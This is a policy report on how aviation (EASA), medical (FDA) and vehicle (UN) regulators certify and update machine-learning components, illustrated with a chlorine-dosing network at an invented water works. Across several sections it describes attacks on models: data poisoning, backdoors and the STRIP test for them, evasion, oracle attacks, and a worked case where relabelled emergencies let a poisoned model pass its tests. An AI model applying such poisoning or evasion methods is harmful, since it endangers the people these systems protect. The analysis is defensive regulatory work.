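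Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured a much larger regression in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, a large language model, whether given numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, so roughly a third or more of the questions went from a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5, an older model from the same company, improved on the same task over the same period. The study is more than three years old, and a small forecasting network fitted to one plant's records may behave quite differently, but the results show that customers cannot assume a later version is at least as good at every task.

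### Five ways a model's behaviour can change

An approval that only requires notice of "changes to the model" will not cover some events that matter. The table shows what a file hash or digital signature can detect in five events at a waterworks.

| Event | What changes | Does a hash or signature detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The supplier fits the parameters again, using new records | A hash shows that the file is new. A signature shows that the supplier approved it. |
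| Fine-tuning | The supplier starts from the existing parameters and adjusts them with a smaller set of examples | The same, provided the check covers every file. Some methods store the adjustments separately and leave the original file untouched. |
| Changed data source | The works replaces a sensor, recalibrates it or takes data from a different system | No. The model file is the same, but its inputs have a different meaning or quality. |
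| Replacement of a hosted model | The supplier runs the model on its own computers and substitutes another version | Not by the works, which has no file to check. It can only ask the supplier for the hash and trust the answer. |
| Drift | The river, the season or the treatment process changes | No. Nothing in the software has changed. |

Retraining and fine-tuning are the only changes that a facility's operator can detect on its own, and the check shows only that the model file is different. The new file can be worse than the previous one even if it is signed.

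Conditions for the other three events need different evidence. For a changed data source, the works could run the old and new sensors side by side for a few weeks and compare the forecasts. For a hosted model, it could send the same test inputs every day and check whether the answers change. This would reveal most large changes, but a supplier's new version could give the same answers to the test inputs and different answers to other inputs. For drift, the works would have to compare forecasts with the chlorine demand it later measured.

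EUCC covers some of this. It counts changes to a product's surroundings as well as to the product itself, so a new sensor might require an impact analysis. It also treats some changes in the development environment as major, such as weaker protection for the integrity of the manufacturer's work. A supplier that moved its training data to a less secure server could therefore need a re-evaluation even if it had not changed any of the model's parameters. The scheme fits drift less well, because it provides for re-assessing an unchanged product when the threats against it change. A river becoming cloudier is not a new threat, although it may make the forecasts as wrong as an attack would.

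### Delay and speed

Suppose the supplier discovers in March that the network underestimates chlorine demand during snowmelt, and retrains it within a week. A review as long as the one for Intel's module would delay the retrained network until the following February. Until then, the works would have to keep using a network with a known flaw or return to conventional control and spend more on chemicals. If an attacker learned of the flaw, they would also have most of a year to exploit it.

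If the works installed the new version at once, nobody outside the supplier would have examined it. This is a serious weakness against data poisoning, because an urgent update is the quickest way for falsified records to affect the system in service. An attacker who knew about a fast route could try to trigger it by falsifying enough readings to make the network look faulty. The supplier might then retrain it in a hurry on those readings.

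The cryptographic programme has already had to trade rigour for speed. Corsec, a consultancy, reports in *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* that only 19 modules had completed validation under FIPS 140-3 by February 2024, although the programme had started accepting them for review in 2022. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* explains that the programme then issued interim certificates after a less rigorous review. These offered less assurance and were valid for two years instead of five. The laboratory also described the queue as much improved by late 2024, but a year later Lawlor reported that the measure had not significantly shortened the process. Both may be right if the interim certificates cleared old applications and new ones soon took their place.

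Automation might reduce the delay without weakening the review. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that let laboratories submit test evidence in a standard, machine-readable form. A supplier of learned components could submit its comparison of the old and new versions in the same way, and an assessor could have the results within hours. However, the tools would only speed up tests that are already defined, and most attacks on models still have no defined tests.

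EUCC allows a manufacturer to install a patch for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory is still examining it. This is a reasonable compromise for code, but it is riskier for a retrained model because correcting one error can introduce others that nobody was looking for. A water treatment works that used such a rule should at least keep the previous version ready to reinstall and measure the chlorine residual independently until the review was complete. Aviation regulators have so far avoided the problem by requiring the model to stay frozen in service, while medical regulators let manufacturers have certain changes approved in advance.

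## Aviation's special condition for machine learning

On 19 April 2022, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, issued a special condition for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. It is titled *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* and usually called SC-AI-01. The document is three pages long, and only one sentence in it binds applicants. That sentence refers to a guidance paper, which contains nearly all the substance, including everything about attackers.

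### How one sentence makes a guidance paper binding

EASA acted because applicants in recent certification projects had proposed to build deep neural networks into their systems. SC-AI-01 supplements two paragraphs of CS-23, the agency's certification specifications for small aeroplanes. Paragraph 23.2500 contains general requirements for systems and equipment, and 23.2510 requires failures to be less likely the more harm they would do. EASA found that these paragraphs did not adequately cover the ethical assessment of AI or explainability, which is whether people can understand why a model gave a particular output. It did not mention security as a gap, presumably because it had dealt with cybersecurity separately in 2020.

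Under the condition, the applicant must demonstrate compliance with "each applicable objective" in Chapter C of EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* (Issue 01, December 2021) and must plan the system's development accordingly. Level 1 covers AI that assists a human.

EASA originally wrote Issue 01 as early advice. It described the 174-page paper as neither definitive nor detailed, and warned that following it would not guarantee approval. SC-AI-01 makes the paper's objectives binding, but not the rest of it. Where an objective states that the applicant "should" do something, an applicant under the special condition has to show that it did. EASA lists "anticipated means of compliance" under many of the objectives, but an applicant could presumably propose another method.

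EASA adopted SC-AI-01 without a new public consultation because the guidance it refers to had already gone through a ten-week consultation in 2021. But SC-AI-01 refers specifically to Issue 01 of that guidance. EASA published a much longer Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024, and on a plain reading, an applicant under the 2022 condition must still follow Issue 01.

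SC-AI-01 is easier to reuse than the FAA's conditions for aircraft networks because it names no applicant, aircraft or product, so EASA can apply the same text to any project that fits. According to its AI roadmap, EASA was using special conditions to apply its guidance to certification projects by May 2023. Each applicant still has to work out which objectives apply and what evidence would satisfy them.

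### The security objectives

SC-AI-01 itself names no security threat. Its introduction lists difficulties with machine learning, such as biased data and unintended functions, but all of them could arise without an attacker. An applicant finds the security requirements only by following the reference to Chapter C, where Issue 01 has two information-security objectives:

- **IS-01:** The applicant identifies the security risks that could affect safety, for the system and its data sets, including threats specific to machine learning.
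- **IS-02:** The applicant documents how it will mitigate the threats specific to machine learning.

The applicant uses the same risk assessment that EASA expects for other aircraft electronics. It identifies vulnerabilities, adds protections until the remaining risk is acceptable, and uses analysis, reviews and security-oriented robustness testing to check that they work. Issue 01 lists two kinds of attack to consider, which are poisoning of the training, validation or test data, and evasion, which it calls "adversarial attacks". The applicant also tailors a list of attack scenarios to its system and sends it to EASA as early as practical, so the agency can object before the design is finished.

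Issue 02 adds a third objective, IS-03, which requires the applicant to verify that its security controls are effective. It also adds "oracle" attacks, in which an attacker sends a model carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs. EASA warns that the damage can go beyond lost intellectual property, because what the attacker learns may help them plan evasion, poisoning or theft of the model.

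EASA suggests STRIP, a technique for finding backdoors, as an example of a test for poisoning. STRIP blends an input with other inputs and checks how the model's answer changes. The answer should vary for an ordinary input, but a backdoor trigger may keep forcing the same one. The technique fits image classifiers better than a network that forecasts chlorine demand, and it would not detect poisoned records that shift the forecasts a little in every kind of water.

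EASA acknowledges in Issue 02 that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases. It therefore assumes that a learned component's protection may weaken faster than that of standard aviation technology, and asks for systems that fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks. This request for safe failure is probably the most useful security advice in either paper. An assessor can check it without knowing every possible attack, by replacing the model's output with the worst possible value and observing what the rest of the system does.

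At the invented water works, the worst value to try would be a dose of zero, which the limiter would let through.

EASA also lets applicants use safeguards around the model to compensate for gaps in explainability or in the assurance of the training process, but not for gaps in the security assessment. A supplier could therefore cite a limiter as one of its protections, but would still have to analyse poisoning.

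Neither issue sets a pass mark for these security tests. EASA does not specify how many attacks to try, how much the attacker is assumed to know, or how often an attack may succeed, and what is acceptable depends on the product. Two applicants could therefore satisfy IS-03 with tests of very different strength.

Issue 02 defines evasion as finding small perturbations of the input that cause large changes in the output. This definition excludes an attack in which an intruder runs a hose of clean water past the sensors, because the change to the input is large and the network responds to it correctly. IS-01 covers the attack because it applies to every security risk that affects safety, but an applicant who worked only from the named attacks could miss it.

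### Learning assurance, step by step

Conventional aviation software gets much of its assurance from traceability. Engineers write down what the software must do, link each requirement to the code that implements it, and test that code. They can't make that link for a neural network that finds runways in camera images, because no particular part of the network implements a requirement such as "recognise the runway in haze".

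Learning assurance is EASA's substitute. It grew out of work with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops AI for aircraft. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* reported that their first joint study defined the framework. EASA and Daedalean published that study in March 2020 and finished a follow-up project in May 2021. A camera-based landing aid from the first project became one of the worked examples in Issue 01.

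1. **Define the operational domain.** The applicant states the conditions in which the system will work, such as the types of runway, the distances, the weather and the light. It then derives a more exact description of the inputs the network will receive.
2. **Manage the data.** The applicant collects and labels images that represent those conditions, checks them for errors and gaps, and records where they came from. It keeps the data for training separate from the data for the final test, since a network can do well on images it has already seen without having learned anything general.
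3. **Train the network.** The applicant chooses the type of network and the training method, records the settings, and compares candidates using validation data. The records should allow someone to examine later how the chosen version came about.
4. **Verify the trained model.** The applicant measures performance on test data that played no part in training. It also checks robustness, for example whether a slight change in brightness makes the network lose the runway.
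5. **Implement the model and verify it again.** Training usually takes place on large computers, and the aircraft has a smaller one. Engineers may have to compress the network or store its parameters with fewer digits, and either can change its answers. The applicant therefore repeats the verification on the version that will fly, which EASA calls the inference model.
6. **Verify the complete system.** The applicant tests whether the camera, network and conventional software together meet the original requirements. Configuration management records which data, settings and software produced which version.

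The fifth step, converting the network, affects security as well as accuracy. It produces a new file with a new hash, so a signature on the trained model does not verify the file in the aircraft. An attacker who tampered with the conversion software could change the model after it had passed its main tests. The applicant therefore needs a record linking the two files and a test of the converted file.

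#### From measured error to expected error

The guidance contains a little mathematics for estimating how a network will perform in service. The in-sample error, E_in, is the average error on the data the applicant used to develop the network. The out-of-sample error, E_out, is the average error to expect on new data from the same conditions. The difference between them is the generalisation gap:

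E_out = E_in + generalisation gap

Suppose the chlorine network has an average error of 0.10 mg per litre on its development data, and the supplier can show that the gap is at most 0.05 mg per litre. The expected average error in service is then at most 0.15 mg per litre, which an engineer can compare with the margin the plant needs.

EASA cautions that these figures are averages. An average error of 0.15 could mean an error of 0.05 on 95% of inputs and 2.05 on the other 5%, which might include most of the readings after a storm. The estimate also assumes that the new data resemble the old and that nobody is choosing the inputs, so it is a poor guide to errors during an attack.

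#### What the steps leave open

Stating the operational domain for the whole system is much easier than translating it into data requirements for the network. "Daylight approaches to paved runways" is clear to a pilot, but it does not specify how many images of wet runways at sunset the supplier needs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that EASA's framework sets high-level objectives but gives only limited guidance on turning operational assumptions into evidence about the network. Until engineers agree on a method, much of the result will depend on the individual applicant and reviewer.

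Learning assurance mostly addresses accidental errors. Its documentation can still help against data poisoning, because a supplier that knows where every training record came from can remove those from a compromised sensor and retrain. Its data quality checks help less, because a careful attacker would supply false records that fall inside the operational domain and look normal. Those records could pass the checks and even seem to fill a gap in the data.

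EASA expects critical systems to need more than one safeguard, such as redundant components or a conventional backup that takes over if the AI fails. When an architecture combines AI with conventional parts, EASA generally wants the conventional parts to have the higher assurance level. It also warns in Issue 02 that duplication helps only if the duplicates make different errors. Two networks trained on the same records may well fail on the same inputs.

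### The 2025 proposal

EASA began turning its guidance into general rules with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment published on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act. EASA wants a framework that first serves the aviation fields the Act identifies and could later extend to others. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the work, names Issue 02 as the basis.

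The new provisions are "detailed specifications", numbered with the prefix DS.AI. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on the drone-rules blog 120magl, summarises several of them. DS.AI.010 defines the scope, DS.AI.040 the process for showing compliance, DS.AI.130 the risk assessment and DS.AI.170 the design of the system around its human users. Applicants would rate hazards from H1 (fatalities) to H5 (no effect) and estimate how likely each one is. These ratings and estimates would set an assurance level between AL2 and AL6, which would determine how much evidence is required.

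The proposal covers AI at Levels 1 and 2, each with two sublevels. The first three columns of the table follow the blog's summary, and the last applies the levels to water treatment.

| Level | Role of the AI | Aviation example | Equivalent in water treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to the information a person has | Enhanced weather radar | A forecast of chlorine demand on a screen |
| 1B | Supports a person's decision | Suggested routes | Pima County's recommended doses, which an operator accepts or declines |
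| 2A | Acts automatically as directed, under supervision | Adjustments to an autopilot | The invented network, if staff watch the dosing |
| 2B | Works with a person and shares tasks | Several air traffic control tasks | A system that runs several treatment steps and reallocates work with the operator |

A plant that doses automatically at night with nobody supervising would probably be at Level 3, which the proposal does not cover.

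#### Limits on criticality

According to 120magl, the proposed specifications do not cover four kinds of AI: systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in service, hybrid AI with a high safety impact, and AI verification tools whose results no person checks independently. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA as saying it set such boundaries so that innovation could develop within manageable limits.

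Simple arithmetic supports the limit on catastrophic failures. In aviation, an event is "extremely improbable" if it happens less than once in a billion hours of operation. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so even 1,000 simulators running day and night would need about 114 years to log that many. Engineers can supplement tests of conventional software with evidence from its design, but they cannot yet do so for a large neural network.

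Water regulators could use a similar limit and refuse to certify a learned component whose worst output could poison or infect people, unless an independent conventional system would block that output. The chlorine network could still be certified if the works also added a minimum dose or an independent check of the residual chlorine.

#### How the proposal treats attacks

EASA has publicly described the proposal mainly in terms of reliability. In its statements to Halldale, it lists unintended behaviour, transparency, uncertain outcomes, performance that varies over time, and data from outside the intended domain. It does not list deliberate attacks, although some would produce the same symptoms. The rulemaking starts from Issue 02, so the three security objectives are the natural source for any provisions on evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks. The final specifications would be weaker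 if they kept only a general duty of cybersecurity, because an applicant could meet it with firewalls and passwords.

Evasion is particularly relevant to the applications under consideration. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a November 2025 presentation by Waller, lists uses such as spotting other aircraft, finding runways, detecting debris and checking drone landing pads for obstacles, all of which rely on computer vision. Anyone who can place an object in front of the camera can influence the system's input without touching the aircraft's network, much as researchers did with stickers on road signs.

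#### Comments and present status

EASA accepted comments until 10 February 2026. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, set out its objections in the Halldale article. It wants human operators to remain the only decision-makers, and it opposes rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they reach a decision. It also insists that a system should not face a lower standard of control because it is labelled "AI".

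The association is right that a new technology should not get an easier test. But a strict ban on systems whose decisions nobody can trace would exclude most deep neural networks, including some that only advise a pilot. EASA instead limits what such networks may do and requires evidence about their behaviour, which seems more workable as long as the limits hold.

The proposed specifications also need a second proposal before they affect ordinary approvals. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that this proposal would follow in 2026. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* explains that it would incorporate the generic framework into the regulations for each field of aviation.

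That step appears not to have happened by September 2026. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and mentioned neither a final decision nor a second notice. So for now, a special condition remains the way to apply the guidance to an aircraft project.

In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the guidance and invited comments until 12 August. It extends the framework to Level 3 and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. EASA still called it "proposed" in the September paper.

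### The missing industry standard

EASA's objectives need detailed methods for meeting them, much as the FAA's network conditions rely on DO-326A and its companion documents. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE (Europe) and SAE (United States) has been writing a standard with such methods for machine learning. The standard has two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983, because both bodies intend to publish it.

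The committee was still working on the standard when EASA issued its guidance in March 2024, and EASA's September 2026 paper does not list it among recent developments. Unless the committee has since finished it, applicants have to agree on many of their methods with EASA for each project.

Even when finished, ED-324/ARP6983 may not address security, as the Aerospace Industries Association's 2024 warning suggests. If it covers only unintentional errors, an applicant could follow it completely and still need another method for IS-01 to IS-03.

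### Why aviation freezes its models

In Issue 01, EASA says it will not accept systems that continue to learn in operation, and the 2025 proposal keeps this exclusion. A maker can retrain its model away from the aircraft and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change process.

The FAA makes a similar distinction in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. It calls a system "learned" if training is over and the model stays fixed in service, and "learning" if the model continues to adapt. The distinction is useful because an authority can test a particular version of a learned system. A learning system may have changed a week after the test, so the authority would have to approve the process that changes the model and trust every version it produces.

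Freezing also makes every aircraft with the same approved version behave the same way given the same input, so investigators can reproduce an incident and a regulator can find every affected aircraft. An attacker can't retrain a frozen model through its sensors. If the chlorine network learned continuously, the intruder with the hose could shift its behaviour a little every day, and no supplier would examine the data or the new parameters before they took effect.

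The main objection to freezing a model is that its operating conditions drift. Airports repaint markings, new kinds of aircraft appear, and cameras deteriorate, so the authority's original test results become a less and less accurate measure of the model's performance.

Attackers also keep learning after the model is frozen. Someone who finds an input that defeats the model can use it, perhaps on every aircraft in the fleet, until the maker replaces that version. The FAA's experience with Bombardier's network ports suggests that this can take a long time even when the repair is a simple lock. A frozen model cannot improve on its own, though one that kept learning might also remain vulnerable to the same input.

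EASA addresses model ageing through monitoring. Under Issue 02, the applicant decides which data to record in service, then sets metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking whether its design assumptions still hold. For aircraft, EASA suggests treating this monitoring like certification maintenance requirements, the periodic checks on which a safety assessment depends, so a model would be inspected on a schedule.

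Checking whether the thresholds are met requires an independent measurement. A runway-finding network's position estimates can be compared afterwards with satellite navigation data. At the water works, comparing forecast and measured chlorine demand is worthless if the same tampered instrument supplies both numbers. EASA asks for proper protection of the recorded data's integrity, which would stop someone from altering the log but not from feeding false readings into it.

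Monitoring can show that a model needs replacing, but someone still has to produce and approve the replacement. The strength of the ageing objection therefore depends largely on how long a controlled change takes.

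## Medical devices and road vehicles: approving updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medical device and its later updates together. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without applying again. For a learned component, this could shorten the wait for a retrained version from months to the time the tests take. Under the UN's vehicle regulations, authorities instead audit how a carmaker handles updates, and the carmaker then judges which updates need approval.

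### The legal basis for a plan

A device that needs FDA review usually takes one of three routes to the US market. For premarket approval, which covers the riskiest devices, the maker must show that the device is safe and effective. In a 510(k) notification, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The De Novo route is for lower-risk devices that have no predicate. On all three routes, the maker normally needs a new submission for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

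The FDA first proposed change control plans in a 2019 discussion paper on machine learning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Congress gave them a statutory basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a maker does not need a new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The device must already be safe and effective without any of the planned changes.

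Section 515C also lets competitors use as a predicate only the version of a device that the FDA reviewed, not a version the maker later changed under its plan. Otherwise a new device could reach the market by matching a version that no reviewer had seen.

The law applies to many kinds of device. The FDA's guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that uses an authorised plan must follow that plan.

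### What a plan contains

A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. It also states how often updates will occur and whether every device will receive the same update. The FDA recommends that the plan include only a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.

The second part is the modification protocol, which sets out the method for making each change under four headings:

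- **Data management:** how the maker will collect, label and store new data, and keep the test data away from the developers.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers a new round of training.
- **Performance evaluation:** the measurements, statistical tests and pass marks.
- **Update procedures:** how the new version will reach users, what the maker will tell them, and how it will monitor the results.

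If a new version misses its pass mark and the maker cannot resolve the problem, the maker must record the failure and keep that version out of service. The protocol should commit the maker to this in advance.

The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of all the changes together. Two harmless changes can still cause problems in combination, for example if one makes an alarm less sensitive and the other allows a noisier sensor.

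The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as with the version before it. Suppose a model detects 95% of emergencies, and the protocol accepts any new version that is at most 2 percentage points worse. If the maker compared each version only with its predecessor, four updates could reduce detection to 87% without failing a test. A plant that retrains its model quarterly could reach that level in a year. Comparing each version with the original as well would stop the decline at 93%.

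Plans can also allow different versions at different sites, but the maker has to describe the local conditions that justify a change. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker retrains a model for ventilator settings for patients at particular hospitals. The dosing network at the invented water works would also need site-specific versions, since its parameters depend on the plant. Approval of a plan could cover one method for producing those parameters, and each plant would then need its own test results.

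The FDA is also willing to consider plans for models that update themselves automatically, which EASA excludes from aircraft. The FDA suggests that makers set limits on how far the updates can go and discuss those limits with the agency before applying.

### Changes that still need an application

A planned change should normally keep the device within its intended use and its indications for use, meaning the condition and patients it is for. The table shows the FDA's examples of these limits, which use invented devices that already have an authorised plan.

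| Device | The maker can proceed under its plan | The maker needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retrain to reduce false alarms while keeping detection within the agreed margin | Claim that the model can now predict instability before it starts |
| Software that analyses images of skin lesions | Add two smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification | Accept images from a heat-sensing camera, or offer the software directly to patients |
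| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retrain for a subgroup of patients named in the plan | Make the same change, but judge the results against a different reference standard |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Improve detection and add X-ray machines, as planned | Also detect a collapsed lung |

The maker has to follow the protocol closely. In the ventilator example, the plan allowed the retraining, but the maker had to apply again because it could not use the agreed reference standard, which is the method for deciding what the right answer was. A maker that departs from its plan can be selling a device that is legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself generally requires a submission too.

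### An update to Fibresolve

Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, without an invasive procedure. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route, together with a plan for updating it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how a later diagnostic update followed that plan.

The updated version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test. The protocol also required a comparison with the prior version on subgroups of patients, to confirm that the update did not perform unacceptably worse for any of them.

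These are sensible tests of accuracy, and the fixed overall targets prevent a gradual decline in overall performance. Subgroup performance is compared only with the prior version, so it could still decline gradually over several updates. None of the tests checks for signs of an attack, so a version with a backdoor could have met every target.

### How many devices have plans

Few makers use the option. For *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, they found 794 devices, and 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan. The FDA authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

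*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher rate for 2024 alone: 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%, had plans. The two studies used different sets of devices, so the figures do not show a rise or fall. The second study also found that only 91 of the 168 devices had public summaries that mentioned cybersecurity.

Dabek and colleagues checked whether the public documents reported four elements: the list of changes, the protocol, the arrangements for notifying users, and the impact assessment. The documents reported all four for 72% of the plans. For about a dozen devices, they did not give hospitals everything the FDA recommends disclosing. The study measured public reporting, not the quality of the plans, so the missing elements may well be in the confidential applications. Neither study shows whether devices updated under a plan perform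 better, or whether the plans would stop a bad update.

The paper calls the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and says the barriers remain unidentified. One plausible reason is that a plan takes work to prepare and is of little use to a manufacturer that seldom retrains its model.

### Security duties under section 524B

Congress added cybersecurity duties for devices in the same 2022 law. Section 524B, in the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, applies to new submissions for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must:

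- submit a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for outsiders to report them;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure;
- provide patches on a regular, justified cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks;
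- give the FDA a software bill of materials that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

The two patching speeds are useful for learned components, because removing a backdoor should not have to wait for a quarterly retraining. The bill of materials is less useful. It would list the software library that runs a neural network, but the law does not mention training data or parameters, so a hospital could have a complete list of components and still not know which records the model was trained on.

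Generative AI complicates the monitoring duty because a device may depend on a large model from another company, which can change that model on its own schedule. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled devices and invited comments until 19 October. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that makers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. The discussion paper sets no requirements, but Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency intends to follow it with formal guidance.

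### Poisoned data and urgent fixes

Change control plans are mainly about performance, but in the guidance's sample questions for the protocol, the FDA asks what controls would prevent or detect someone maliciously adding or deleting training, tuning or test data. It also asks how the maker would trace data problems, manage the cybersecurity risks of updates and return devices to a previous version. These questions give a reviewer a good reason to examine data poisoning, but they don't set a standard for passing, and the FDA notes that not every question will apply to every device.

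The FDA also recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data, which would make it harder for an attacker who falsified records at one hospital to corrupt the test as well. A water works cannot easily do the same, because a network fitted to one river has to be tested on that river. The nearest substitute would be a separate set of instruments at the same plant, with records that the supplier and ordinary operators cannot edit.

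Without independent test data, an attack can look like an improvement. The maker of the patient monitor in the FDA's examples wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. An attacker could relabel some genuine emergencies as harmless in both the training and the test data. The retrained model would then stay silent in similar cases, and the test would count that silence as correct. The false alarm rate would fall, as planned, and the model would pass.

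If the maker discovers the poisoned records, it could delete them, retrain the model and install the result under its plan, provided the plan covers this kind of retraining and the maker can still follow the protocol. If the test data are also corrupt, the maker may need a new test set or a different way of establishing the right answers, which the protocol might not allow. The pass mark could also be wrong. If the poisoned model scored 96% on the corrupt test, a sound replacement that scored 93% on clean data would appear to be worse. In either case, the maker could need to make a new submission when it most needs to replace the model quickly.

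Returning to an earlier version would be faster, but it only helps if that version predates the attack. If the attacker added the false records gradually over a year, the last clean version might be several updates old and poorly suited to current conditions.

**Urgent security fixes.** Many conventional patches need neither a plan nor a new submission. If a manufacturer fixes a flaw in password-checking software, and the fix could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it documents the change in its quality system and installs it. The FDA excludes such changes from the plan.

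A fix that involves retraining is harder. If researchers find a way to mislead the model, the maker might retrain it on examples of the attack, which could change its answers for ordinary patients. This change would probably be significant. Section 524B requires a patch for a critical vulnerability as soon as possible, but section 515C exempts only changes consistent with the plan from a new submission. Neither section has an exception for a security fix that the plan does not cover.

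A maker could reduce the problem by including security retraining in the original plan. The plan would name a trigger, such as a confirmed attack, and describe tests on both ordinary and manipulated inputs. This seems possible in principle, because the FDA accepts changes intended to maintain safety. But the FDA also wants planned changes to be specific, and a maker can't specify in advance how it will respond to a kind of attack that researchers haven't invented yet.

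### The UN rules for vehicles

Carmakers face the same need for fast updates on a much larger scale, since one update may go to a million cars. In June 2020, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and Regulation 156 on software updates. Countries that apply them use type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle type before the maker can sell it. The European Union has required compliance with Regulation 155 for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles instead.

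#### Regulation 155: cybersecurity

Under Regulation 155, the carmaker needs two approvals. The first is a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, which is the set of processes it uses to identify risks, test its vehicles, manage its suppliers, and detect and respond to attacks. The authority or a technical service audits these processes, and the certificate lasts at most three years.

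The second approval is for the vehicle type, and the carmaker cannot obtain it without the first, which is for the organisation. The carmaker identifies the type's critical elements, assesses the risks to them, and shows that its protections are proportionate and that it has tested them. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle.

An annex lists threats that the carmaker must consider, including attacks through its own servers and through the update process. One listed threat is manipulating what a sensor measures, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. Like the hose at the water works, this attack involves no break-in, and its inclusion gives an assessor a reason to look for similar attacks. The annex does not name data poisoning, but the general duty to assess risks is broad enough to include it.

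At least once a year, the carmaker reports to the authority on what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, and confirms that its protections still work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate. This yearly check is valuable for an AI model that stays the same while attackers learn, because it applies even when the carmaker changes nothing.

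#### Regulation 156: software updates

Regulation 156 has the same structure. The carmaker needs a certificate for its software update management system, again valid for at most three years, and then an approval for the vehicle type. The regulation defines software to include data as well as instructions, so it covers a neural network's parameters, whereas it is unclear whether a grid operator's baseline has to record them.

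Before each update, the carmaker identifies the target vehicles and confirms that the new software is compatible with them. It must protect the update from tampering. If an over-the-air update fails to install, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

The carmaker also has to decide whether the update affects the type approval, and record its reasoning. It considers whether:

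1. the update would change any entry in the documents that supported the approval;
2. the earlier test results would no longer cover the updated vehicle;
3. the update would add, change or disable functions in a way that matters for the approval.

If the answer to any of these is yes, the carmaker goes back to the authority for an extension or a new approval. Otherwise it can install the update and keep the record for a later audit.

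The second test is the difficult one for a learned component. A carmaker that replaces the map display can reasonably argue that the old braking tests still hold. If it retrains the network that recognises lane markings, it cannot know whether the old results hold until it repeats the tests, because retraining can change any of the network's outputs. A cautious carmaker would repeat them before deciding, but a less cautious one might argue that the approval is unaffected because the function and its limits are the same, and the authority might not examine that argument until the next audit.

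Authorities identify approved software through a number called the RXSWIN, where X stands for the regulation concerned. Anyone with standard equipment can read it from the vehicle, or the carmaker can declare the software versions instead. For each number, the carmaker keeps a register of the software versions and the data, such as hashes, used to check that the files are intact.

The RXSWIN changes only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars with the same RXSWIN could therefore run different parameters if the carmaker judged that the retraining did not affect the approval. An inspector would have to compare the cars' files with the register to tell them apart.

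#### Automated driving

Regulation 157 applies these rules to automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control the speed of a car on motorways and similar roads. The carmaker complies with Regulation 155 to show that the system is protected against attack, and with Regulation 156 to show that its updates are sound. The system has its own identification number, R157SWIN.

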